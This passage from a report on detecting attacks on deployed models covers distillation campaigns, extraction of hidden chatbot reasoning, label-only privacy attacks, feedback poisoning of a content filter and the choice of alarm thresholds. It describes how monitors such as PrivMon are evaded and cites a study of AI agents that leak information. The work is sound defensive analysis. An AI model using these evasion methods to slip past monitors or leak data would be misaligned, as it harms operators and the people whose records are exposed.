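Timing gave stronger evidence in the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic detected while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, but hundreds of apparently unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together.

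It is unclear how much the copying helped. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, which would come to roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The article describes Claude as an unusually good teacher of agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, but predicts that this advantage will shrink within months as other models catch up.

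### Giving copiers less to collect

Besides detecting copying attempts, these companies now try to hide their models' reasoning, which copiers want most. Current chatbots usually work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers show customers only a summary of this reasoning or none of it.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 per cent. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, adds that the reduction was in reasoning tokens, that the false positive rate was below 0.1 per cent and that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company had also made it harder to use proxy networks to probe Claude's reasoning repeatedly.

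These figures are impressive, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed them. Anthropic can measure how much data copiers collect only in the campaigns it has found, so if a copier changed methods and escaped notice, the reduction would look larger than it was. The false positive rate could refer to requests or to accounts, and the burden on honest customers would be quite different in the two cases.

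OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published two weeks earlier on 30 September 2026, described a related campaign that the company had first seen in early July. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, explains that they moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and then asked the model to write it out legibly.

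OpenAI's next model made that harder by tying the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If somebody rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. When they tried to recover the reasoning behind the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKDIARIO. The test used six attacking models.

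This test measured how well the system resists extraction, and it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI detects copying traffic. The safeguards included a model trained to refuse, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and changes to the API, so the result doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed. The test also doesn't cover copiers who are satisfied with ordinary answers. OpenAI looks for those campaigns separately by comparing requests and accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and sharing indicators with other providers.

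It is also unclear how much protection hiding a model's reasoning gives. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several ways of altering a model's output to make it less useful as training data. Removing the reasoning cut a copy's score in mathematics from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent but had no effect on its programming, and the other methods did little harm even in mathematics. This matters for Anthropic because the largest campaign it reported targeted programming and the use of tools.

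OpenAI's own study also had mixed results. The company trained two versions of the same model, one on exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. OKDIARIO reports that the version trained on exact reasoning usually did better at the start. After further training, it kept its lead only when both versions could use the maximum amount of computing tested, and the other version did better with less.

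### Whether copying is theft

Anthropic called the February campaigns illicit and said they violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all classed such campaigns as breaches of their terms, which is a contract violation and a weaker accusation than theft. Fortune (2026), covering Anthropic's allegations, raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The boundary is not obvious, because developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. CNAS points out that some companies, including OpenAI, even offer customers tools for distillation.

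LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, examined whether copying a model could count as trade secret theft. Trade secret law protects only information its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can obtain a chatbot's ordinary answers. LawAI thought the companies' best argument was that copiers go to unusual lengths, such as running coordinated proxy accounts, and so learn more than an ordinary customer could. It thought the case would be different if copiers obtained full reasoning that the company keeps private. OpenAI's September report alleges something very close to that, so the argument for theft now seems stronger than it was in February, at least for the campaign the report describes.

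The accused companies have said little in these reports. In October, Anthropic said that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

An operator can close an account for breach of contract without settling the legal question, but it needs clear terms to do so. For example, a marketplace might train a small filter on the content filter's answers so that its app can check pictures offline. This customer's activity would look just like that of a rival making a copy, so the operator would have to rely on the contract to decide whether to object.

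### Linking accounts that query a predictive model

Payment details, network addresses and timing are as useful to the operator of a classifier as they were to Anthropic, because they don't depend on what the model does. The operator of the content filter could link accounts that share a payment card, pool the queries from each linked group, and run one of the detectors on the pool. This would fix VarDetect's problem with 1,000 small accounts, if enough of them shared a card. The operator wouldn't need to link every account this way, because comparing queries found most of the others in Khilar's simulations.

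Timing can supply lines that payment data misses. Suppose two unrelated accounts are each active in 24 hours of a 720-hour month. If those hours were random, the accounts would coincide on average in

$$\frac{24 \times 24}{720} = 0.8$$

of them. If both kept to the same 160 working hours, the average would be 3.6. Two accounts that coincide in 20 hours may well have the same operator. They may also be two shops that upload their new stock every night at midnight, and 20,000 accounts make nearly 200 million pairs, among which some odd coincidences are certain. The operator should want a second signal before acting.

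Shared payment cards and network addresses can have innocent explanations. A web agency may pay for ten clients with one card, and customers of the same cloud provider may share network addresses. Someone copying the model can also avoid these signals by buying separate cards and addresses, though each one adds to the cost of the copy.

Copying might also be easier to detect after the operator releases a new version of the filter. A rival who wants an up-to-date copy has to collect new answers, and the easiest way is to resend the old pictures. The operator could look for groups of accounts that resend a large set of pictures soon after each update. Honest clients also retest the filter after an update, but each would normally send its own pictures from one account.

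Other parts of the chatbot companies' experience don't transfer. Anthropic could recognise a family of prompts by their wording, but a photograph of a lamp contains no instructions that would hint at why somebody sent it. The February campaigns also used more accounts than the content filter has customers, whereas 200 accounts would be enough to copy an image classifier in ten days. The operator would therefore have a much smaller group to find and much less time to find it.

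A classifier also has no hidden reasoning to protect. The nearest equivalent is the score, which the operator can withhold, but customers have to receive the label because it is the product. Pal and colleagues mention proposals to distort the probabilities that a model returns, but these don't help if the model returns only labels. They also mention a proposal to deliberately return wrong labels with a low probability. For the content filter, that would mean sometimes blocking a lamp or publishing a knife to spoil a rival's training data, and paying customers would have reason to complain about either.

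## Detecting attempts to expose training data or corrupt the model through feedback

Someone may query a hospital's model to learn about the patients whose records were used to train it. Withholding scores makes this harder, but membership inference and model inversion are both possible with labels alone.

### What labels reveal about training records

An attacker who can't see how certain a model is about a record can estimate that certainty by altering the record until the model's label changes. If this takes a large change, the model is unusually certain, and the record was probably in the training data. Finding the smallest change that alters the label is the same task as evasion, and attackers use the same tools for it. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 4,000 to 5,000 queries per record for two such attacks. Another attack uses far fewer queries, either 5 or 11,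 to check whether the label stays the same when a picture is slightly shifted or rotated.

Model inversion with labels takes far more queries. Ko and colleagues counted about 57,000 per face against a face-recognition model. The attacker starts with a picture that the model labels as the target person, sends random variations of it, moves the picture toward the variations that keep that label, and repeats the process. A second network, trained on public photographs, keeps the result looking like a face. This attack poses little risk to the content filter, because with only two labels the attacker would get a typical banned picture at best.

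All these attacks send runs of similar queries, so a detector that compares queries can look for them as it does for evasion.

### PrivMon

Ko and colleagues built PrivMon to detect label-only privacy attacks on image classifiers. It needs only the stream of queries, so a company can add it to a model that somebody else trained. Like Chen's detector, it flags a picture whose embedding is too close to those of earlier queries. It computes the embeddings with AlexNet, a publicly available image network, and looks for only the two most similar pictures among the last 5,000 queries from all users. PrivMon then rejects the flagged query or returns a random label.

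To find the two pictures, PrivMon converts each embedding into a code of 2,048 bits. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the embedding lies on. If the angle between two embeddings is $\theta$ degrees, they get the same bit with probability

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180}$$

The codes of two embeddings 10 degrees apart share about 94 per cent of their bits, while those of two embeddings 80 degrees apart share about 56 per cent. Comparing the codes is much faster than comparing the embeddings.

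The table shows some of the results. For membership inference, a success score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For inversion, the score is the share of faces the attacker reconstructed.

| Attack | Pictures | Queries per target | Success without PrivMon | Success with PrivMon | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, smallest change | CIFAR-10 | 4,233 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.0% |
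| Membership, smallest change | CIFAR-100 | 3,954 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0% |
| Membership, rotation | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| Membership, rotation | CIFAR-100 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 3.8% |
| Membership, shifting | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.9% |
| Membership, shifting | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 4.5% |
| Inversion | FaceScrub | 57,779 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| Inversion | CelebA | 56,780 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.0% |

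CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrities' faces. Ko and colleagues also tested the smallest-change attacks on traffic signs, where PrivMon made them no better than guessing.

PrivMon raised its first alarm at the second query of the smallest-change attacks. The paper is less clear about inversion, giving two queries in the text but 256 and 258 in a table, with a 2 in brackets beside each. Even 258 queries would be less than half a per cent of the number the attack needs.

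The results are weakest for the attacks that need the fewest queries. The shifting attack still scored 0.74 on CIFAR-100, and stopping it on that dataset meant refusing 4.5 per cent of innocent queries. At that rate, the content filter would refuse 45,000 innocent pictures a day.

Ko and colleagues ran Blacklight, the fingerprint detector, on the same attacks. It was ineffective against shifting on CIFAR-100, because moving a picture by one pixel changes most of the values that the fingerprint depends on. Against inversion, it did as well as PrivMon on CelebA and slightly better on FaceScrub. They argued that an attacker could avoid Blacklight by leaving out the very similar queries at the start of an inversion. This may be hard to do without weakening the attack, since inversion succeeded for at most 16 per cent of faces when they tested an attacker who left out every query similar enough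 to alert PrivMon.

An attacker can also evade PrivMon by waiting between queries. Its memory of 5,000 queries covers about seven minutes of the content filter's traffic, so someone who sends one rotated picture every eight minutes never has two in memory at once and can send all 11 in 80 minutes. Ko and colleagues calculated that waiting would stretch an attack of 50,000 queries to 250 days, which is a good defence against inversion but doesn't help against rotation. They also simulated an attacker who investigated 2,500 pictures in parallel, sending one query about each in turn, and PrivMon missed at least 90 per cent of the queries for both rotation and shifting. Extending the memory to 100,000 queries lowered the attacks' scores to between 0.50 and 0.65, but raised the false positive rate to between 5 and 10 per cent. The content filter receives 100,000 queries in only 2.4 hours, so an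 attacker who waited that long between rotated pictures would still finish in about a day.

A separate memory for each account would help here. An average account takes 100 days to send 5,000 queries, so the attacker would need several accounts instead of just waiting a short time.

Ko and colleagues also tested attackers who used their own copy of AlexNet to design queries that PrivMon would treat as dissimilar. PrivMon missed all of these queries, and membership inference reached 0.81 on CIFAR-100. PrivMon works only on images, whereas the most sensitive records are often tables in hospital or lender databases.

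### Queries that match training records

In the O'Reilly post, Hall suggested a simpler check for such rows. The operator compares each live query with the data used to develop the model, then records and investigates any query that is identical or extremely similar to a record in that data. Unlike PrivMon, this check needs only one query, so it would also catch an attacker who asks about a thousand different people once each.

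The check for queries that closely match training records can flag legitimate users. Suppose a lender trained its model on 50,000 past applications. A borrower who repaid her loan and wants another may submit nearly the same information as before, and a new applicant may happen to have the same age, income and address history as somebody in the training data. Similarly, if a marketplace supplied training pictures for a content filter, a seller who relisted a lamp with one of those pictures would set off the check.

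The pattern of queries across an account is more informative than a single query that matches a training record. An applicant asking about herself is normal, but a broker's account that matches 300 training records in a week needs an explanation, which may be that the broker arranged those loans. An attacker who doesn't know who was in the training data will also ask about many people who weren't, which lowers the share of queries that match.

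The operator should hide the result of this check from the sender. If the lender refused or delayed only the queries that matched training records, an attacker could infer which records were in the training data. Hall proposed recording and investigating matches, which avoids this problem as long as the model answers as usual. The check requires a searchable copy of the training data close to a public service, so the lender has to protect that copy as carefully as the original.

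### Attacks that need only a few queries

A first answer can already be a clue. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, describe a basic attack in which the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. If the model is right about a share $a$ of its training records and a share $b$ of new ones, and the attacker asks about equal numbers of each, the guess is right with probability

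$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

An attacker can guess whether a person's record was in the training data by checking whether the model labels it correctly. If the model labels all its training records correctly but only 60 per cent of new ones, this method is right 70 per cent of the time on an equal mix of the two. The attacker sends only one query per person, so comparing queries cannot detect the attack.

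More sophisticated attacks can also use single queries. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, trained their own models on similar data and used them to alter each picture just enough that a model not trained on it would mislabel it. If the target model still labelled the picture correctly, they concluded that it was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, 96.2 per cent of the pictures they flagged were training pictures, but they found only 5 per cent of all the training pictures. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, also proposed a single-query attack, but Peng and colleagues considered it ineffective when the attacker wants few false positives.

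The 96.2 per cent figure depends on half the test pictures having come from the training data. It implies that the attack wrongly identified about 0.2 per cent of the other pictures as training data. If only one in 100 of the people an attacker asks about were in a hospital's training data, the same error rates would make about 20 per cent of the identifications correct. That is a much weaker result, but still worrying for a patient with a rare disease.

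Some attackers send most of their queries before they investigate any particular record. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, needed only 5 to 30 queries per record after a one-time set of 20,000 ordinary-looking queries. Fifty accounts at the content filter could send that set in eight days at the average rate. In *LoMime* (2026), the attacker first copies the model and then investigates records on the copy. According to Hamdache and colleagues, the strongest versions of this attack need up to a million queries to make the copy and none after that. An operator might catch this preparation with the methods for detecting copying, but would probably not recognise it as a threat to anyone's privacy.

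Explanations can reveal more about training data than labels do. Hamdache and colleagues studied services that explain their decisions, as US law requires lenders to do when they refuse credit. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her with £2,000 more income, that figure shows how far she is from the model's decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels needs thousands of queries to estimate that distance. The researchers first used as few as 30 records, known to be inside or outside the training data, to set a distance threshold for judging whether other records were in it. They then needed one query per person, with success rates of up to 0.95 in tests on four tabular datasets and two image datasets. The lender can't simply withhold the explanation, and the query looks like any other application.

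An alarm also comes too late for answers the model has already given. The operator can close the attacker's account, but the attacker still knows whether the neighbour's record was in the hospital's data.

### Differential privacy

The alternative is to limit what the model can leak. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a fixed factor, written $e^\varepsilon$. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can influence a training step and adding random noise. An attacker who starts with even odds can then guess membership correctly with probability at most

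$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1 + e^\varepsilon}$$

This limit is 52.5 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 73 per cent if it is 1, and over 99 per cent if it is 5. It applies to any number of queries from any number of accounts, and even to someone who steals the model. The operator can enforce it without logging queries.

However, the noise makes the model less accurate, which in a hospital may mean missed diagnoses. Peng and colleagues tried six defences against their single-query attack. Those that reduce memorisation of the training data, including differentially private training, worked only at strong settings that also lowered accuracy.

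The guarantee also covers only a single record, but a person may have many. If a face-recognition model learned from 20 photographs of one employee, the factor for all 20 is $e^{20\varepsilon}$, so at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the limit on guessing accuracy rises from 52.5 to 88 per cent. Ko and colleagues make a similar point about inversion, that hiding one photograph does little when the model can learn the same face from the others.

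Differential privacy has to be applied during training, so an operator that rents a finished model can't add it. Monitoring and returning less information are two of the few options left. An operator that trains its own model on medical or financial records should probably start with differential privacy and use monitoring to catch the long, noisy attacks, particularly inversion.

### From user reports to a new model

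The operator has more time to detect poisoning through feedback. Clients' reports of wrongly blocked pictures are stored until the operator retrains the content filter on Monday. The new model then decides which pictures to block, and those decisions prompt the next reports. Because a false report can't affect the filter before Monday, the monitor belongs between the store and the retraining, where it can spend hours checking each batch. A model that learns continuously from every report leaves no time for this check, so its operator may want to add a delay.

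*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to confuse Gmail's filter. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't report how much spam got through. On its research site, Securelist, the security company Kaspersky cites the Gmail attacks and says it considered poisoning a far greater danger to its own anti-spam model than altered inputs, because outsiders can't query that model directly.

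### How false reports move a cut-off

Suppose the content filter's operator also resets the cut-off every Monday. It chooses whichever of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 makes the fewest mistakes on 1,200 recent pictures, with labels from staff and from client reports. Then 12 accounts controlled by knife sellers each report 15 blocked knife pictures as mistakes, which adds 180 false examples:

| Score | Labelled banned | Labelled allowed | False "allowed" reports |
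|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 80 | 320 | 0 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 120 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 160 | 40 | 130 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 388 | 12 | 0 |

The mistakes at each cut-off are the banned pictures below it plus the allowed pictures above it:

| Cut-off | Mistakes without the false reports | Mistakes with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 + 132 = 212 | 80 + 312 = 392 |
| 0.85 | 200 + 52 = 252 | 200 + 182 = 382 |
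| 0.90 | 360 + 12 = 372 | 360 + 12 = 372 |

The operator would otherwise keep the cut-off at 0.80, but the false reports make 0.90 appear to be the best choice. Every knife picture that scores between 0.80 and 0.90 then gets through, without the sellers having to alter any photographs.

### Checks before retraining

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. If the operator counted at most three reports from each account, the 12 accounts would contribute only 36. Moving the cut-off even to 0.85 takes at least 41, so it would stay at 0.80. He also mentions giving each further report from the same user less weight. If an account's second report counted as half, its third as a third and so on, its 15 reports would count as about 3.3, and those from all 12 accounts as just under 40.

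Both measures only just work here. With 14 accounts, the sellers could get around the limit of three reports per account. The operator therefore also needs to look for linked accounts, using the same payment, network and timing records that help expose copiers. A strict limit is also unfair to a large marketplace, which may have hundreds of genuine mistakes to report. Staff could check a sample of each client's reports by hand and raise the limit for clients who are usually right, although patient attackers could earn that trust by submitting honest reports first.

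Sudden shifts in the labels are another sign. In the example, the share of "allowed" labels among all the pictures rises from 38 to 46 per cent, which might be mistaken for normal variation. Among pictures that score between 0.80 and 0.90, it rises from 30 to 52 per cent. An operator who checks each score range or kind of picture separately is therefore more likely to notice the shift. It may have an innocent cause, such as a new client that sells kitchen knives and keeps having its pictures blocked.

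The operator can then test the retrained model before using it. Bursztein suggests running it on live traffic alongside the previous model without acting on its output. Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 pictures that the filter blocks each day score between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version would allow all 3,000, and staff who checked a hundred of them would soon find the pictures of knives.

Comparing each new model only with last week's misses slow attacks. If the sellers moved the cut-off by 0.01 a week, no weekly comparison would show much, but after ten weeks the cut-off would have gone from 0.80 to 0.90. Comparison with a model frozen before the attack began would show the whole change. Hall wanted operators to keep a trusted older model for such comparisons and to take serious precautions against anyone altering it. But a frozen model's outputs also differ from the new model's for harmless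 reasons, and more so each month as the pictures people upload change. The operator has to replace the frozen model from time to time, ideally with a version whose training data staff have checked by hand.

Bursztein's third check is a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before launch. The poisoned version would fail this check if the dataset contained enough knife pictures with scores between 0.80 and 0.90. The check would be less useful against poisoning that targets a single picture, unless the dataset included that picture. Hall also mentions Reject on Negative Impact, which removes training examples that make the model less accurate. The operator needs trustworthy labels to measure that accuracy, because if the test data included the false reports, honest labels might appear to make the model less accurate.

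If poisoning gets past these checks, the operator can restore an earlier model and delete the false reports, provided it kept that model and a record of who reported what. Knife pictures that clients have already published will stay up until somebody finds them.

Attackers also use feedback to get innocent content penalised. In 2017, according to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. At a marketplace, a lamp seller could report a competitor's lamps as banned goods. Bursztein advises checking whether reports are genuine and looking at other evidence before imposing penalties. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback arranged it, because Google had seen many cases in which attackers promoted other people's legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get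 innocent users penalised.

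## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent queries. Anthropic claims a lower rate than this for its safeguards against copying. Suppose 10 of the content filter's 1,000,000 daily queries are hostile, and a monitor with the 0.1 per cent rate detects 95 per cent of the hostile ones. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

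If a share $h$ of all queries is hostile, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of the hostile queries and a share $f$ of the innocent ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{hd}{hd + (1-h)f}$$

People tend to ignore the base rate, $h$, when they judge an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a hypothetical small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real.

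Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the content filter's monitor caught all 10 hostile queries, that share would rise from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 instead would raise it to 49 per cent. Even that might be too low, because Axelsson thought most operators would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

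An operator can also discard ordinary traffic first, so that attacks make up a larger share of what remains. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (Drew, Zinar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at the security company CrowdStrike. It checks queries to company directories of users and computers, which intruders search for targets. Administrators send many of the same queries for legitimate reasons. The team started with about 6 billion queries from 367 customers and discarded those that had recently been common at the same customer, which left 1.3 million. It counted 8,344 of these as malicious because the same user had set off another, more reliable alarm at around the same time. That is 0.6 per cent of the remaining queries, compared with about 1.4 in a million before the filtering. The filter also discarded any malicious queries that looked common,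 and the team's detection rates don't count them.

A second check on each alarm has a similar effect. If it confirmed 95 per cent of the content filter's true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 9 true and 10 false alarms would remain each day. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

### Counting alarms by account

An attacker who needs many queries sets off many alarms, often on just a few accounts. Suppose four accounts each send the content filter 250 probing queries in a day. With the original detection and false positive rates, the monitor raises about 950 true alarms and 999 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are now real, and each hostile account has more than 230 of them. The false alarms are spread over a pool of nearly 20,000 other accounts, an average of 0.05 per account.

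If false alarms are independent of each other, an innocent account that averages $\lambda$ of them a day gets exactly $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The table uses this formula, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, for a service with 20,000 accounts:

| Alarms in a day before the operator flags an account | Innocent accounts flagged across the service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 975 a day |
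| 2 | 24 a day |
| 3 | 2 every 5 days |
| 4 | 1 every 200 days |
| 5 | 1 every 55 years |

With a threshold of five alarms, the operator would still flag each hostile account after five or six probing queries. But the threshold has to suit the detector. Chen's distance detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, so an account that sent 250 queries would never reach five alarms.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues generally for patience in responding to alarms. Because few users are hackers, a company that acts on every alarm spends heavily on false ones, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course.

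The operator also has to set the false positive rate for the unit it will act on, which here is an account's whole day. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of AI agents that leak information, shows how much this matters. It set a threshold that about 5 per cent of harmless calls would cross. Because each episode has many calls, a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak anything contained at least one alarm. With 20 independent calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. When the study instead let 5 per cent of harmless episodes set off an alarm, the monitor caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

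Large customers need a higher threshold for the same reason. A marketplace that sends 5,000 pictures a day would average five false alarms a day and reach a threshold of five on more than half of all days. It would reach a threshold of 15 about once in 12 years.

These figures depend on false alarms being independent, but in practice they often arrive together. A shop that photographs one lamp from thirty angles can set off a dozen alarms in a minute. If a tenth of the filter's false alarms came in bursts of ten, each from one account, the operator would flag about ten innocent accounts every day instead of one every 55 years. Four of the 14 flagged accounts would still be hostile, a far higher share than under 1 per cent, but the same shops might be flagged repeatedly.

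False alarms can also cluster among people with unusual needs. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a chatbot's safeguards wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions in one chemistry test and 26 per cent in a harder one. At the higher rate, a chemist who asked 20 such questions in a day would get about five false alarms on average, while most other users might never get one.

The count also fails if the attacker has enough accounts. A thousand hostile queries spread evenly over 500 accounts come to two each, so no account reaches the threshold of five. With a threshold of two, the monitor would catch about 450 of the 500 if it still detected 95 per cent of the queries, but it would also flag 24 innocent accounts a day, plus those with bursts.

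Counting alarms by group of linked accounts is probably better. If shared payment cards or timing linked the 500 accounts into groups of ten, each group would have about 19 alarms. Groups of innocent accounts also collect more false alarms than single accounts, but if the operator sorted all 20,000 accounts into groups of ten, only about one innocent group every three days would reach five alarms.

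### Choosing a threshold from costs

Hooda and colleagues note that designers of detectors based on similar queries usually pick thresholds by hand to keep the measured false positive rate low, which guarantees nothing about detection. The alternative is to estimate what each mistake costs. Suppose four hostile accounts attack the content filter each day, and each one the monitor misses costs £1,000. An analyst spends £10 worth of time on every flagged account. Analysts wrongly block one in 20 of the innocent accounts they check, at a cost of £200 in refunds and lost business, or £10 per innocent account flagged. The operator has tested three settings:

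| Setting | Hostile accounts caught each day | Innocent accounts flagged each day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 1 | £2,040 |
| Middle | 3 | 20 | £1,430 |
| Loose | 3.6 | 300 | £6,436 |

The middle setting is cheapest. The loose setting catches 0.6 more hostile accounts a day but costs about £5,600 more in analysts' time and wrongly blocked customers, so it is worth choosing only if a missed account costs more than about £9,300. It also needs 76 hours of analysts' work a day, compared with about six for the middle setting.

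Without a monitor, the four attacks would cost £4,000, so the loose setting is worse than having no monitor. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* also concluded that an intrusion detector can leave a company better or worse off, depending on its detection and false alarm rates.

The cost of a miss is the hardest number to estimate. An operator can try several values and see whether the best setting changes. In this example, the middle setting stays cheapest for any value between about £390 and £9,300, so a rough estimate would be enough.

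Google DeepMind assigned weights to errors, rather than monetary costs, when it built a monitor for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The last weight was low because the team considered occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable.

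These weights make the false-alarm rate count ten times as much as the miss rate, but the same ratio doesn't apply to individual false alarms and misses. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as 10,000 false alarms. An operator that copies such weights without considering its own base rate could end up with a very different policy from the one it intended.

CrowdStrike set its thresholds by how many false alarms customers would tolerate, and Drew and colleagues aimed for fewer than one per customer per day. Their most sensitive setting averaged 0.99 and caught 65 per cent of the queries labelled malicious, but only 9 per cent of its alarms were real. The strictest setting averaged 0.17 and caught 30 per cent, and 21 per cent of its alarms were real. A limit like this is easy to explain to the people who read the alarms, but it doesn't account for how much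 damage a missed attack does.

An operator can also use two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent those between the thresholds to a large language model. Sending about 8 per cent of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either model alone, although the uncertainty in these results was large. The content filter's operator could similarly run a quick comparison on every picture and a slower one on those that fall between the thresholds.

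### Replaying innocent traffic

The first test is to run the monitor on recorded traffic and count false alarms. The operator might choose thresholds using one month's queries, freeze them, and run the monitor on the next month's. *NOS-Gate* (2026), which tests an intrusion detector for home internet gateways, follows this procedure and reports both the target and achieved false alarm rates.

The false alarm rate on new data can differ noticeably from the rate a threshold was chosen to allow. In part of their project, Drew and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of data to allow at most one false alarm per customer per day, then measured the rate on another. The measured rate ranged from 0.82 to 1.19 and exceeded the limit in three of five tests. For the three settings described earlier, they chose the thresholds on the test data, so those results probably look slightly better than they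 should.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of research on intrusion detection, found that some researchers had saved several versions of a detector during training and reported the one that scored best on the test. When the auditors used the final version instead, the average score fell in 26 of 30 configurations. The auditors also warn that a threshold set on harmless data may not produce a steady number of false alarms later.

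The sample has to be large. If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ independent innocent queries, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that its false positive rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches in 10,000 small pictures, which therefore rules out a rate above 0.03 per cent. At that rate, the content filter could still raise up to 300 false alarms a day. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the operator would need 300,000 innocent queries without a false alarm, and more in practice because pictures from the same shop are not independent.

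The operator should replay whole accounts with their queries in the original order, because shuffling would break up the bursts that cause the most trouble. It should also put all of an account's queries in either the training set or the test set. Drew and colleagues split their data by user in this way so that their model couldn't score well by remembering who had been malicious. Someone also has to review a sample of the alarms, because recorded traffic may contain real attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

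### Simulated attacks and useful measures

The next step is to add simulated attacks to the replayed traffic. These should include evasion, copying and attempts to expose training data, at different speeds and from accounts of different sizes. The innocent traffic has to vary too. Axelsson discussed a large US military test in which detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them, but their false alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, so a detector with too narrow a definition of normal behaviour would have looked better than it was.

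The share of hostile queries detected is a poor measure of success on its own. What matters is whether the operator can act before the attacker succeeds. If the monitor detects a share $d$ of probing queries and the operator flags an account after $k$ alarms, the attacker can send an average of

$$\frac{k}{d}$$

queries first. With a threshold of five and 95 per cent detection, that is about five queries. With 20 per cent detection it is 25, which would still stop the knife seller before his fortieth attempt. At 10 per cent it is 50, and he would usually succeed.

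Dividing the number of queries an attack needs by this figure gives the number of accounts it would use up. If the operator closed each account after 25 queries, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take about 40 accounts. The operator can then estimate the cost of opening that many. Testers should also record how many hours analysts spend on the resulting alarms and how often they recognise the attack, since a correct alarm is no use if the analyst dismisses it.

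### Attackers who know about the monitor

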